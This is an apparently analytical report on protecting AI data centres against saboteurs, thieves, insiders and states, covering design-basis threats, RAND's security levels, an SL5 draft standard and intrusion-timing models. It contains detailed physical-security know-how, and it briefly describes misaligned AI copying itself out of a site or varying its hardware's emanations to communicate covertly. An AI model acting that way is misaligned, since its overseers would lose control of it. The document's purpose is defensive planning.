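The evidence would be little help in deciding whether to hire more guards at the example campus. Suppose extra guards would cost $5 million a year, the industry's figure for staff to counter a violent insider. A six-month outage would cost the owner about $1.3 billion in idle halls, so the guards would pay for themselves if they prevented one such outage every 260 years. No threat assessment can reliably distinguish a once-in-260-years attack from a once-in-1,000-years attack, so two analysts with the same files could honestly disagree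 about whether to hire the guards.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a reactor releases radioactive material, much of the harm falls on its neighbours. If a thief copies model weights and misuses the model, the victims may have no connection to the developer. An owner who counts only its own losses would therefore tend to set the DBT too low from the public's point of view, which is an argument for having a public authority approve it. But the authority may require too much security, since it doesn't pay for it.

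### A DBT for the example campus

The owner's security staff might give the board the following page. The numbers are invented, and a real site would keep its own confidential.

| Attribute | Saboteurs | Thieves | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Stop the computing | Copy model weights and leave unnoticed | Copy weights or tamper with hardware |
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 4 | 1 |
| Skill | Can plan a diversion; have watched the site from outside | Experienced burglars who know the layout of the halls | Trained technician |
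| Tools and weapons | Hand and power tools, firearms, one car bomb equivalent to 225 kg of TNT | Hand and power tools, no firearms | Tools that technicians may carry in the halls |
| Inside help | None | One passive insider | Outside backers, who can also tamper with one part before delivery |
| Vehicles | One car | One van | None inside the fence |
| Aircraft | Up to 3 small drones, each carrying up to 5 kg | One drone, for observation only | None |
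| Computer attack | None | Can disable one alarm or camera system | Misuses a valid account |
| Willing to kill or die | Yes | No | No |

The DBT excludes any air attack beyond the three small drones, meaning missiles, larger drones or more drones at once, whoever launches them. The country's defence ministry is responsible for stopping such attacks. The owner remains responsible for getting staff to safety, keeping a recent checkpoint at another location and having a plan to restart. The board approves the DBT after the ministry and the police have commented, then reviews it every 12 months and within 30 days of an attack on any data centre in the region.

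Each entry sets a design requirement. The number of intruders determines how many guards must arrive within 240 seconds, and the size of the bomb determines how far away cars must be kept. Because the thieves can disable one alarm system, the halls need a second, independent one. The three columns are separate because a single attacker with the saboteurs' bomb, the thieves' patience and the technician's access would be expensive to defend against and unlikely in practice.

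The exclusion needs the ministry's written agreement. Without it, nobody has agreed to defend the site against missiles. Even with it, the ministry may offer little protection in a war, when it also has cities and air bases to defend. The ministry would probably be responsible for defending against strikes like Iran's on Amazon, but the owner would still bear the financial loss from idle halls.

The DBT does not require the site to stop six armed saboteurs, and the police need 12 minutes to arrive. The document doesn't spell out this gap, but the board should know about it when it signs.

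### Arguments for a fixed threat

A written design-basis threat (DBT) makes security testable. If it specifies four intruders, four role-players can attack the site, and the owner and the inspector can agree on whether the guards stopped them. Without a stated number, the owner could blame any failure on an unrealistically strong attack, and the inspector could always demand more protection.

The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat Helps Strengthen Physical Protection Systems* recommends a national DBT as a consistent basis for requirements at all facilities, and as a way to make protection effective without overdesign. Protecting against the same threat can still cost some sites more than others. A site with wide grounds can keep a car bomb at a distance with a cheap barrier, while a cramped one may have to rebuild a wall. The commissioner who suggested exempting cramped plants was trying to address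 this difference, but exemptions would have given those plants' neighbours less protection.

Owners can also budget for a fixed threat. The Nuclear Energy Institute could price the defence against individual weapons because the NRC's draft named them. The institute estimated that the industry had spent over $1.2 billion on security between September 2001 and June 2004, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites. The example campus spends $18 million in less than three days. The comparison is loose because the estimate is two decades old and most of the money went on ground defences, but it suggests that an owner of an AI data centre would have trouble arguing that it can't afford a nuclear-style ground defence.

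### Arguments against it

Critics say that the DBT becomes an upper limit on security. GAO found some support for this. Plants had designed their security around the DBT, so their ability to withstand an attack depended on how closely it resembled the DBT. The usual tests could not reveal this weakness because the mock attackers had to keep to the same limits. One plant did exceed NRC requirements by installing detection equipment on its outer perimeter. The NRC also approved an option for plants that beat two mock attacks to volunteer for a harder one, but the volunteers are likely to be the plants that need it least. It is better to build in a margin above the DBT from the start. The IAEA suggests that states consider this for new facilities, because upgrades cost more once a site is running.

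A fixed threat can also favour hardening over changes to the site. An inspector can easily compare a barrier's rating with the car bomb in the table. A second substation would help against the car bomb, the small drones and perhaps a missile that the DBT excludes, but the owner would get no credit for protection against the missile. An owner who only wants to pass the inspection may therefore buy the barrier even where the substation would protect the campus against more kinds of attack.

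The complaint that a DBT lags behind events is harder to answer. The NRC added vehicle bombs to its DBT after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle's intrusion at a nuclear plant. Truck bombs had killed hundreds of soldiers in Beirut ten years earlier. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC took 19 months to issue a new DBT, and plants had another 18 months to comply. Eleven sites needed longer, often because bullet-resistant steel was scarce. The NRC did order interim measures within months of the attacks, and the IAEA recommends agreeing in advance on extra measures that operators can switch on when the threat rises. Such measures help with guards and patrols but do much less where the remedy is a new wall or a different layout. Iran apparently switched from drones to cruise missiles against Amazon in much less time than the IAEA's normal period between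 reviews.

Updating a DBT also reopens the argument over cost. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to rewrite its security rules. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules had for too long reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) attacked the proposal as a way to save reactor owners money while weakening protection. Both objections can be right, because a rule can be out of date and its replacement weaker.

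Finally, attackers could learn from a published DBT what they have to exceed. The NRC therefore publishes the general description and keeps the numbers secret. GAO notes that this secrecy has made it difficult for the agency to reassure people who doubt that the plants are safe. It also hides only part of what an attacker would want to know, since anyone can see that the public rule doesn't mention aircraft. Knowing the numbers would be of limited use to a group attacking on the ground. If the group learned that the limit was four, it could recruit a fifth member, but each recruit is another person who might talk or turn out to be an undercover agent. Drones are much easier to add without that risk, so secrecy matters more for the aircraft entry in the table than for the number of people.

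## Setting the level of attacker for an AI site

The owner of the example campus had to invent the attackers in its design-basis threat (DBT) because there is no official DBT for AI data centres. The usual starting point is RAND's (2024) scale for the theft of model weights, which matches five kinds of attacker to five levels of security.

### RAND's five levels

RAND ranks attackers from OC1 to OC5 by operational capacity, meaning the operation they can mount given their numbers, skill, time, money and existing access. A site at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably thwart an OC1 attacker, and so on up to SL5 and OC5. The table combines the attacker definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, with the main physical measures RAND adds at each level.

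| Level | People, time and budget | Typical attacker | Physical measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | Those of an ordinary cloud provider |
| 2 | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hacker | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a visitor log |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less | Crime syndicate, well-funded terrorist group, disgruntled employee | Guards or locks at all times, frequent searches for intruders, routine searches for planted devices |
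| 4 | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, state resources | Intelligence agency on a standard operation | More guards and electronic surveillance, a log of all access, no devices near the weights |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public's, several years, $1 billion, state resources | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | Still more guards, supervision of everyone inside, rigorous device inspections |

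RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including armed break-ins and military takeover. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker. RAND then generally put each countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it counters. The levels are cumulative, and the higher ones also require independent layers of security (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5) so that one unknown flaw does not expose the weights.

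In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. It found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public commitment. RAND has since argued in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) that owners could build one restricted kind of site to SL5 with proven technology.

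The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. They also disagreed more about physical intrusion, eavesdropping, supply chains and spies than about ordinary hacking. The scale is therefore least reliable for the methods that physical security has to counter, particularly when a state uses them.

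A level also describes protection against a single operation, and a site may face many. Suppose the example campus could stop 95% of OC4 operations. If it faced ten and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. Stopping 99% would reduce this to about 10%. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations of this kind a year across all their targets. Real attempts would not be independent, since a failed one may alert the guards or teach the attacker something. But an owner who considers the attacker's strength and ignores the number of attempts will probably overestimate the site's security.

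### Why the scale suits theft better than sabotage

RAND considered only the theft of weights, and left protection against tampering and loss of computing capacity to later work. It assumed that each kind of attacker on its scale can do everything the weaker kinds can. This simplification is reasonable for theft, because copying terabytes unnoticed takes skill, patience and access, and states have more of these than other attackers do.

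The scale fits destruction less well than theft. The Nashville bomber acted alone, so he would rank near the bottom by numbers, yet he disabled a telephone hub for days. SL4's ban on devices near the weights would not have stopped a vehicle in the street. An owner who chose SL2 because nobody more capable than a lone hacker was interested in the site could still lose the substation to one person with a truck.

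Some measures against theft help a saboteur. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability, for example by refusing to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. That refusal closes a route for thieves but may keep the halls idle for longer after an attack.

Research secrets need a separate assessment too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research secrets at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. Their framework describes the protection an owner would need against a given attacker, but they don't recommend a level for anyone and leave the owner to decide which attackers to plan for.

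### The first standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists. They assume an attacker equivalent to RAND's OC5, a group of about 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of the public's and can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

The draft mainly addresses a developer whose models can almost carry out AI research by themselves. Rival states would have strong reasons to steal such a model, or to stop the developer from having it. The draft therefore covers tampering and loss of availability as well as theft, and it includes research secrets and the data that goes into and comes out of a model.

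The draft takes its physical requirements from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for its most secret rooms, but doesn't apply all of them to every site. Which ones apply depends on whether the owner is worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage, stolen research secrets and AI systems acting on their own. An owner therefore has to decide what the site must withstand before adopting the standard.

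So far, the draft's physical measures mostly protect information. They apply to "Red Zones", the areas where protected information may be stored or processed. On the example campus, these would include the halls but normally not the substation, generators or cooling plant. The draft requires someone to respond to an alarm within five minutes where sensitive material is outside a safe. The campus's guards would meet this requirement because they can respond in four minutes.

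The draft also requires each group of systems with direct access to the weights to be in a single facility, on an isolated network with a strict limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives. These rules make theft much harder, but they make spare copies more expensive because each one needs another protected facility. They would also make it harder to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge may prove infeasible.

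They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Only people with the highest internal clearance could enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. But a company lacks a government's powers to investigate applicants, and an attacker with years to spare can get someone hired. An owner defending against this level of attacker may therefore need the state's help with hiring, even for technicians.

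The draft treats misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as another insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the site. Thiergart and colleagues leave specific measures to later versions because many defences against states should also help against misaligned AI. This seems right for the limit on outgoing data, but walls and guards help less because the model is already running inside them. Misaligned AI could also threaten the cooling. At a July 2026 workshop, a speaker from the computer maker HPE gave a talk on AI systems that manage a data centre's computing, liquid cooling and energy use (agenda in NIST, 2026).

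This first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and hardware purchases. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The owner of the example campus could wait for that decision before hiring extra guards, but adding electromagnetic shielding to a finished hall full of racks would be slow and expensive. The owner may therefore have to pay for some protection against a state before knowing whether the site will need it.

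### What official guidance and law leave open

The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed the most widely used security standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. Outside classified settings, they rarely recommend enough protection against emanations. For now, the foundation advises starting from an established catalogue of security measures, such as NIST's SP 800-53, and adding requirements specific to AI. Thiergart and colleagues built their draft this way. The approach saves work, but leaves each developer to choose its own additions until the industry agrees on a common set.

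In its AI Action Plan, the US government called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson is a step towards them, but it covers only the computing environment. It leaves the physical site, supply chain and staff to a "correlative initiative". In late August the draft's NIST web page listed no companion document, and NIST does not appear to have published one since.

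NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes an effort to develop standards and lists construction, power and physical security among its workshop topics. The workshop agenda included a session on facilities, a talk by Tomlinson on a framework for a data centre security standard, and a talk on a RAND standard for SL3. It listed no standard for SL4, the level at which an owner first has to plan for a state's intelligence agency. A designer starting work now can't wait for the missing standards, because the site's layout is among the first things to be fixed and the hardest to change.

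The NIST draft is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a lawyers' article on Mondaq, predicts that the final version may still enter government purchasing rules and private contracts, as earlier NIST publications did. If that happens before the companion appears, a contractor could have to meet detailed NIST requirements for its servers but none for its perimeter fence.

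Existing law deals with parts of the problem. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises US owners to consider government review of foreign investment and property purchases, the Justice Department's data security programme, and export controls. These rules affect who can invest in a site, who can obtain sensitive data and where advanced chips can go. None imposes a general duty to defend a data centre against a stated attacker, as the NRC's rule does for reactors.

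Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice, which developers may choose to sign, asks them to specify the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. In effect, signatories have to write part of a design basis threat, but they choose the most capable attacker it covers. A separate EU directive, NIS2, requires companies that sell data centre services to manage risks to their systems' physical surroundings. Its preamble excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes, which could include a developer's own training site.

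The UK government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave them more government support in emergencies but did not by itself create legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed such duties for larger data centres, mainly to protect their network and information systems.

It's also unclear who should pay for stronger protection. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that by 2030 the United States will need at least $500 billion more for AI computing than currently projected, and $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences. The second sum is 0.4% of the first, and the same share of the example campus's capital cost would be about $46 million. That would pay for fences and guards, but probably not for defences against a state prepared to spend $1 billion.

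### Whether states would sabotage a rival's AI site

States at war have already attacked data centres, though it is unclear whether AI was the reason. A peacetime attack would need a stronger motive, because it could start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI could provide that motive.

The argument starts from the possibility that one state will build an AI system far more capable than people in most fields. That state might then dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and they have the means because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to disrupt. Their options escalate from spying and covert interference with training, to cyberattacks on power and cooling, to physical strikes. A government that expects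 such a response should decide that a race for dominance isn't worth starting.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already roughly describes relations between the major powers, and they want governments to make it more stable. Their proposals include making clear which projects would provoke which response, and building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

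Critics doubt that the threat would work reliably. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would struggle to follow a rival's progress well enough. A satellite can show how many cooling fans a site has, but not whether the model inside has improved. A state might therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false one. Peter Wildeford is similarly sceptical in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025).

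The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while this version requires a state to attack first. The target might be a nuclear power that has not attacked anyone. If leaders doubt that a rival would take that risk, the threat is much less effective. Covert sabotage is less risky and has a precedent in Stuxnet, the malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. But Stuxnet only delayed Iran's programme, and an attack on a data centre might also only delay a developer that has a checkpoint elsewhere.

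Delay could still be worth a lot to a rival. A six-month outage at the example campus would cost $1.3 billion, more than the budget of the largest operation on RAND's scale. If two developers were months apart, the delay could decide which of them finished first. As with theft, the lack of known peacetime cases is only weak evidence that no state has tried.

If the threat of sabotage does deter states from racing to build advanced AI, hardening data centres could weaken that deterrent. A state whose data centres could survive an attack would have less reason to hold back, and its rivals might decide to strike before the hardening was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a government crash programme to build superintelligence would provoke countermeasures of this kind.

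The opposite argument is that fragile sites make a crisis more dangerous. If a cheap attack can disable a rival's AI overnight, each side may feel pressure to strike early. Terrorists or criminals could also cause an outage that a government blames on its rival. Nuclear strategists often favour missiles that can survive a first strike, because a state that has them doesn't have to launch in a hurry. This reasoning applies only partly to data centres, because one that survives an attack lets a state finish the project its rivals fear rather than retaliate.

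The effects of hardening depend on its kind. Fences, guards and barriers against car bombs barely reduce a major state's ability to strike, but they do stop weaker attackers from starting a crisis. Missile defences could change the balance between states. Strict network isolation is harder to judge because it protects the weights but also makes covert sabotage and spying harder. A rival could then know less about the project and have fewer options short of a physical strike.

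The owner of a private site can harden it against the attackers in an ordinary design basis threat (DBT) without much concern for strategic stability. Decisions about missile defence belong with the government, which has to deal with a rival state's response.

### Levels for the example campus

The board of the example campus sets a separate level for each thing the site holds. It chooses OC3 for the weights because the developer keeps its most capable models elsewhere. Before any of those models moves to the campus, the board must approve a higher level and the site must meet it. The architects leave room for shielding and extra checkpoints, which would be hard to add later.

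The earlier DBT allows for up to four thieves, while RAND's OC3 includes ten people. The figures are consistent because RAND counts everyone working on the operation, most of whom would never come near the fence. The saboteurs have no OC number, so the table describes them by what they bring.

| What the campus holds | Attacker level chosen | Who answers for anything stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and checkpoints | OC3: up to four thieves on site, or one technician with outside backers | The national counter-intelligence service, under a written agreement; the owner limits the number of copies and reports suspected theft |
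| Research secrets | OC2: the site holds only the code it needs, and researchers work elsewhere | The developer's head of security, who can move the code or raise the level |
| Trustworthy hardware and models | OC3: an insider, or tampering with one part before delivery | The counter-intelligence service for tampering by a state; the owner tests parts and keeps clean checkpoints elsewhere |
| Computing, power and cooling | Up to four armed saboteurs, one car bomb and three small drones | The police for larger groups on the ground, though they need 12 minutes to arrive; the defence ministry for missiles, larger drones or more drones; the owner for restarting and for the financial loss |
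| Staff and contractors | The same saboteurs | The police and defence ministry, as above; the owner for shelter and evacuation |

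## Hardening against intruders

The design-basis threat (DBT) for the example campus includes up to four saboteurs or four thieves on the ground. Guards can stop them only if they learn of the intrusion early enough and the barriers then hold long enough. In the 1970s, engineers at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to calculate whether a nuclear site meets these conditions.

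### Detect, delay, respond

Sandia's method divides protection into detection, delay and response. *Physical Security Modeling* (Osborn, 2020) includes alarm assessment in detection, because someone has to look at a camera and decide whether a person or a fox set off the sensor. Fences, walls and doors provide delay. Response covers the guards' journey and what happens when they arrive.

The probability of interruption is the chance that guards reach an intruder before he finishes his task. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) describes a pocket-calculator program, EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), for estimating it. The user lists the intruder's steps in order and enters a duration and a chance of detection for each. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* presents the same model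 in an appendix.

The table does this for an invented route into one of the campus's halls. Each sensor is at the start of a barrier, and all the times are fixed.

| Step | Chance of detection | Duration | Time left when the step starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 10 s | 410 s |
| Yard | none | 20 s | 400 s |
| Outer door | 0.9 | 60 s | 380 s |
| Corridor | none | 20 s | 320 s |
| Hall door | 0.9 | 120 s | 300 s |
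| Task at the racks | none | 180 s | 180 s |

The campus's guards need 240 seconds to respond. An alarm at any of the three barriers gives them enough time, so the intruder succeeds only if all three sensors miss him. The probability of interruption is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.995.

The hall door is the critical detection point, the last point on an intruder's route where detection gives the guards enough time to respond, with a minute to spare. A sensor at the racks wouldn't improve their chance of stopping the intruder in time, because guards who set out when it triggered would arrive a minute late.

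The police need 720 seconds to respond, but an intruder can complete the whole route in 410. If the campus relied on the police, the probability of interruption would be zero, no matter how good its sensors were.

Suppose the owner adds barriers at the hall door that take another 350 seconds to break through. An alarm at the fence now leaves the police 760 seconds to respond, and one at the outer door leaves 730, so they can arrive in time after either. An alarm at the hall door leaves 650 seconds, which is too few. The probability of alerting the police in time rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

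If the owner had put the same barriers, with their 350 seconds of delay, at the fence, only the fence alarm would give the police enough time, and the figure would be 0.5. Barriers therefore tend to be more useful close to the target, where they delay the intruder after he has passed more of the sensors, while sensors tend to be more useful near the edge of the site.

Good sensors are largely wasted if they are put in the wrong place, as an example from Bennett and Sasser shows. A saboteur passes a camera that detects 30% of intruders, then two doors whose sensors each detect 97%. Guards take four minutes on average to respond, and the probability that they interrupt him is only 0.35. The camera accounts for 0.27 of this, because the saboteur usually finishes before guards alerted at either door can reach him. Raising the camera's detection rate to 80% increases the probability of interruption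 to 0.75. Halving the guards' response time increases it to 0.91.

### The weakest route

An intruder can choose his route, and a site may have hundreds. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a Sandia text for the International Training Course, rates a site by its least protected route. To find that route, analysts draw the site as nested areas and list every way through each boundary, including walls, windows and ducts. A campus with two ways through the fence, three into the building and three into the hall would have 18 routes to the racks. A thief must also get out and may leave by a different route, which makes 324 possible round trips.

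Strengthening a single barrier can therefore waste money. If an intruder could break through the wall beside the strengthened hall door in 150 seconds, the whole route through the wall would take 440 seconds and the police figure would be zero again.

The campus has an even weaker route. A saboteur attacking the outdoor plant needs 10 seconds to get past the fence, 20 to cross the yard and 30 to damage the equipment. The guards would arrive three minutes after he finished, and the police 11 minutes after. The campus scores zero against this attack, although the route into the hall scores 0.995.

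The owner could build an enclosure around the plant with a sensor that detects 90% of intruders and walls that take 220 seconds to breach. An alarm there would leave the guards 250 seconds, which is just enough, and the figure would rise to 0.95. But the enclosure would have to surround all the equipment the halls depend on, let air through to the cooling fans and leave room for cranes. It would also do little against drones, so moving or duplicating the plant may be a better use of the money.

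### What the fixed numbers leave out

The police figure of 0.95 depends on a margin of only ten seconds at the outer door. The full EASI model allows for variable times. For each sensor it uses the chance of an alarm, *A*, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the message reaches the guards. It also uses *R*, the chance that guards alerted at that point arrive in time. With three sensors, the probability of interruption is

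*A*₁*R*₁ + (1 − *A*₁)*A*₂*R*₂ + (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)*A*₃*R*₃

Each term is the chance that a particular sensor raises the first alarm and the guards then arrive in time. If the guards have *m* seconds to spare on average, with a standard deviation of *s*, EASI approximates *R* as e^(1.7*m*/*s*) / (1 + e^(1.7*m*/*s*)), which is one half when *m* is zero.

Suppose the response time has a standard deviation of 60 seconds and everything else stays fixed. The guards' figure falls only from 0.995 to about 0.98, but the police figure falls from 0.95 to about 0.64. Another 110 seconds of delay at the hall door would raise the police figure to about 0.96. A designer who uses fixed times should therefore check the margins as well as the result.

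Alarm messages can also fail to reach the guards. If each message has a 90% chance of getting through, EASI gives 0.98 for the original route with fixed times. In EASI, each message gets through or fails independently, so a second alarm can make up for a lost first one. However, if a single radio fault would block all the messages, the figure is 0.9 × 0.995, or about 0.90.

The time spent assessing an alarm is added to the guards' 240 seconds. If the control room took more than a minute to decide that an alarm at the hall door was real, the guards would arrive too late and the figure would fall to 0.95.

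False alarms make slow decisions more likely. KL Security's *SCIF Container Series*, a vendor's guide to US government secure rooms, gives a limit of one false alarm per 30 days for each section of the alarm system. Animals and weather would make this limit hard for outdoor sensors to meet. Even if every section met it, a fence with 40 sections could produce more than one false alarm a day and nearly 5,000 in ten years. Guards who had never found an intruder in that time might be slow to respond to the next alarm.

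Deception affects the calculation more than any of this. The International Training Course teaches analysts to consider force, stealth and deceit, because a barrier's delay and chance of detection depend on which one the intruder uses. An intruder with a stolen badge that opened every door on the example route would need only 220 seconds: 20 for the yard, 20 for the corridor and 180 at the racks. Even if the gate raised the alarm as he walked through, the guards would arrive 20 seconds too late, so staff at the gate would have to stop him themselves.

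The guards also have to defeat the attackers once they arrive. Sandia's engineers call the chance that they will the probability of neutralisation, and multiply it by the probability of interruption to rate the whole system. Osborn gives 85% as an example of the overall rating a regulator might require. With a probability of interruption of 0.995, the campus's guards would have to win at least 85.4% of the time to reach that rating. In Osborn's case study of a fictional plant, the guards arrive one second before the attackers complete their sabotage, which is technically in time but leaves them hardly any chance of preventing it.

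The International Training Course multiplies the two probabilities in its exercises, but describes this way of rating a route as "now-discredited". The formula is sound if the second probability is the guards' chance of winning in the same circumstances. The problem is probably that a crude estimate based on numbers, weapons and arrival times ignores how a particular attack unfolds. A diversion, for example, could delay the guards and split them up. Analysts now write detailed scenarios and simulate them, so EASI is mainly useful early in a design, for finding routes on which guards cannot arrive in time.

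### Covert entry

A covert intruder may have all night if nobody notices him, so *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), recommends different approaches to forcible and covert attack. Owners should deter forcible attackers, detect them as early as possible and delay them until help arrives. To protect against espionage, they should use barriers, access control and detection in layers built outwards from the asset.

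NPSA puts detection ahead of delay in the covert case because a spy, unlike a saboteur, can still fail after getting in. A spy who has planted a listening device fails if the owner finds and removes it the next day.

An owner who searches regularly is more likely to find a planted device the longer it stays in place. If each weekly search has an independent 30% chance of finding the device, the owner has a 76% chance of finding it within four weeks and a 97% chance within ten. Real searches would do worse, because a device that one search misses is probably well hidden from the next.

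This reasoning applies better to tampering than to the theft of model weights, where the alarm must sound before the drive leaves the site. The campus therefore needs detection close to the racks and exit routes that slow thieves down enough, even those who hope to go unnoticed.

NPSA also draws attention to openings other than doors. Cooling ducts big enough for a person need grilles. Someone inside could pass a drive out of the secure area through a smaller duct, bypassing the checkpoint, so NPSA suggests covering such ducts with mesh. Cable pits need locks and alarms. Rooms where outside telecoms networks connect to the site count as part of its boundary, although the site's owner may not control the companies that use them.

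### Secure rooms under ICD 705

ODNI's *ICD 705* requires US intelligence agencies to process, store, use and discuss their most sensitive information in accredited rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). The SL5 draft's physical requirements are based on this directive.

Thiergart and colleagues likewise require the walls, floor and ceiling of a secure area to form one continuous enclosure. The draft bans windows unless safety codes require them, and any window must stay shut and block light and radio signals. The builder must keep the enclosure intact wherever a pipe or cable passes through. Sensors cover every entrance, and motion detectors cover the space inside. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow a colleague in.

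A data hall is harder to enclose than an office because it needs far more power and cooling. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) calls for as few openings as possible in floors and ceilings. This is difficult when hundreds of racks need liquid coolant, so before construction starts, the architects have to plan to route the pipes and cables through a few protected points.

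An enclosure can meet ICD 705 without being strong. One suggested wall has three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound insulation between them. Other designs add metal mesh or plywood for rooms where secret material is outside a safe and no other security layers surround the room. These walls help prevent eavesdropping and make it hard to get in without leaving traces. They would not delay four people with power tools for long, so a compliant hall may still need stronger barriers.

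The same caution applies to alarm response. The SL5 draft limits response time to five minutes, or 15 minutes where staff have locked the sensitive material in an approved container. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lets the official who accredits a room extend the time to up to 15 minutes if there are other layers of security, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate. The campus's police could respond in 12 minutes, which meets the 15-minute limit, but their probability of interrupting an intruder on the original route is zero.

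Running racks can't be locked in a safe at night, so the longer limit mainly suits spare drives and written secrets. An alarm at the hall door leaves exactly 300 seconds, so even a five-minute response is slightly too slow. If the guards always took the full five minutes, the figure would fall from 0.995 to 0.95.

Under the draft, the developer's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the room. This is practical for a private company, but it lets someone whose employer wants the hall open decide whether it is ready. An outside inspector with access to the construction records would be a better check.

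The standard may also change. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, describe a 2025 update as the largest in 15 years, with significant changes to address radio and electromagnetic threats. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, still gives the end of 2028 as the deadline for US secure rooms to comply with ICD 705. But the property firm Cushman & Wakefield reports that a memo of 4 May 2026 removed the planning mechanism built around that date and left version 1.5.1 in force. The firm expects stricter requirements for secure rooms eventually, so the architects of a new hall would be wise to leave space to meet them.

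### Emanation shielding

To keep emanations from reaching eavesdroppers, the SL5 draft requires metal shielding around the secure area and filtered power lines, and allows only wired equipment. Racks that process the protected models also need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

A reduction of 100 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The requirement is strict partly because a single gap can easily undo it. A rack left badly closed, so that it weakened signals by only 40 decibels, would leak a million times as much power as a properly sealed one, and far more than the other 3,000 or so racks on the campus combined. Fisher describes a properly built secure room as immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping, but a room stays that way only if people maintain its doors, filters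 and seals. Shielding also doesn't stop somebody from carrying a recorder in and out.

Shielding matters more for encryption keys than for the weights. An eavesdropper who could recover 1,000 bits a second from a hall would need about a quarter of a second to capture a 256-bit key, but over 250 years to capture one terabyte of weights. The key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted weights, so an owner can also reduce the risk by making encrypted copies hard to steal.

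Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary the electromagnetic signals from its hardware to communicate with the outside. The slow transmission rate would matter less in that case, because a short message could be enough.

The board could reasonably defer full shielding at OC3, the campus's chosen level. But the space the architects reserve for it needs a strong enough floor and few openings from the start.

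### Insiders, contractors and deliveries

A technician who works in the halls doesn't have to break through any barriers. The International Training Course describes insiders as formidable because they combine knowledge, access and authority. It uses worksheets instead of its route software to analyse them. Analysts consider both what an insider could do alone and how one could help outsiders, for instance by disabling a sensor or slowing the guards.

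The SL5 draft's escort rule also covers vendors' engineers, and the owner must log everything they do. The draft's two-person rule works only if the second person understands the work. A guard may see nothing odd when a technician fits an extra device, but another technician might notice. If a competent partner notices 70% of wrongful acts, and an attacker needs three separate acts, the chance that all three go unnoticed is less than 3%.

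That calculation fails if the partner is part of the plan or always ignores what a friend does. The US government guidance behind the draft suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. It also advises owners to consider emergencies that need an immediate response. Someone dealing with a fire or a large coolant leak can't wait for a second authorised person, so the owner should decide beforehand who may enter alone and how to check the hall afterwards.

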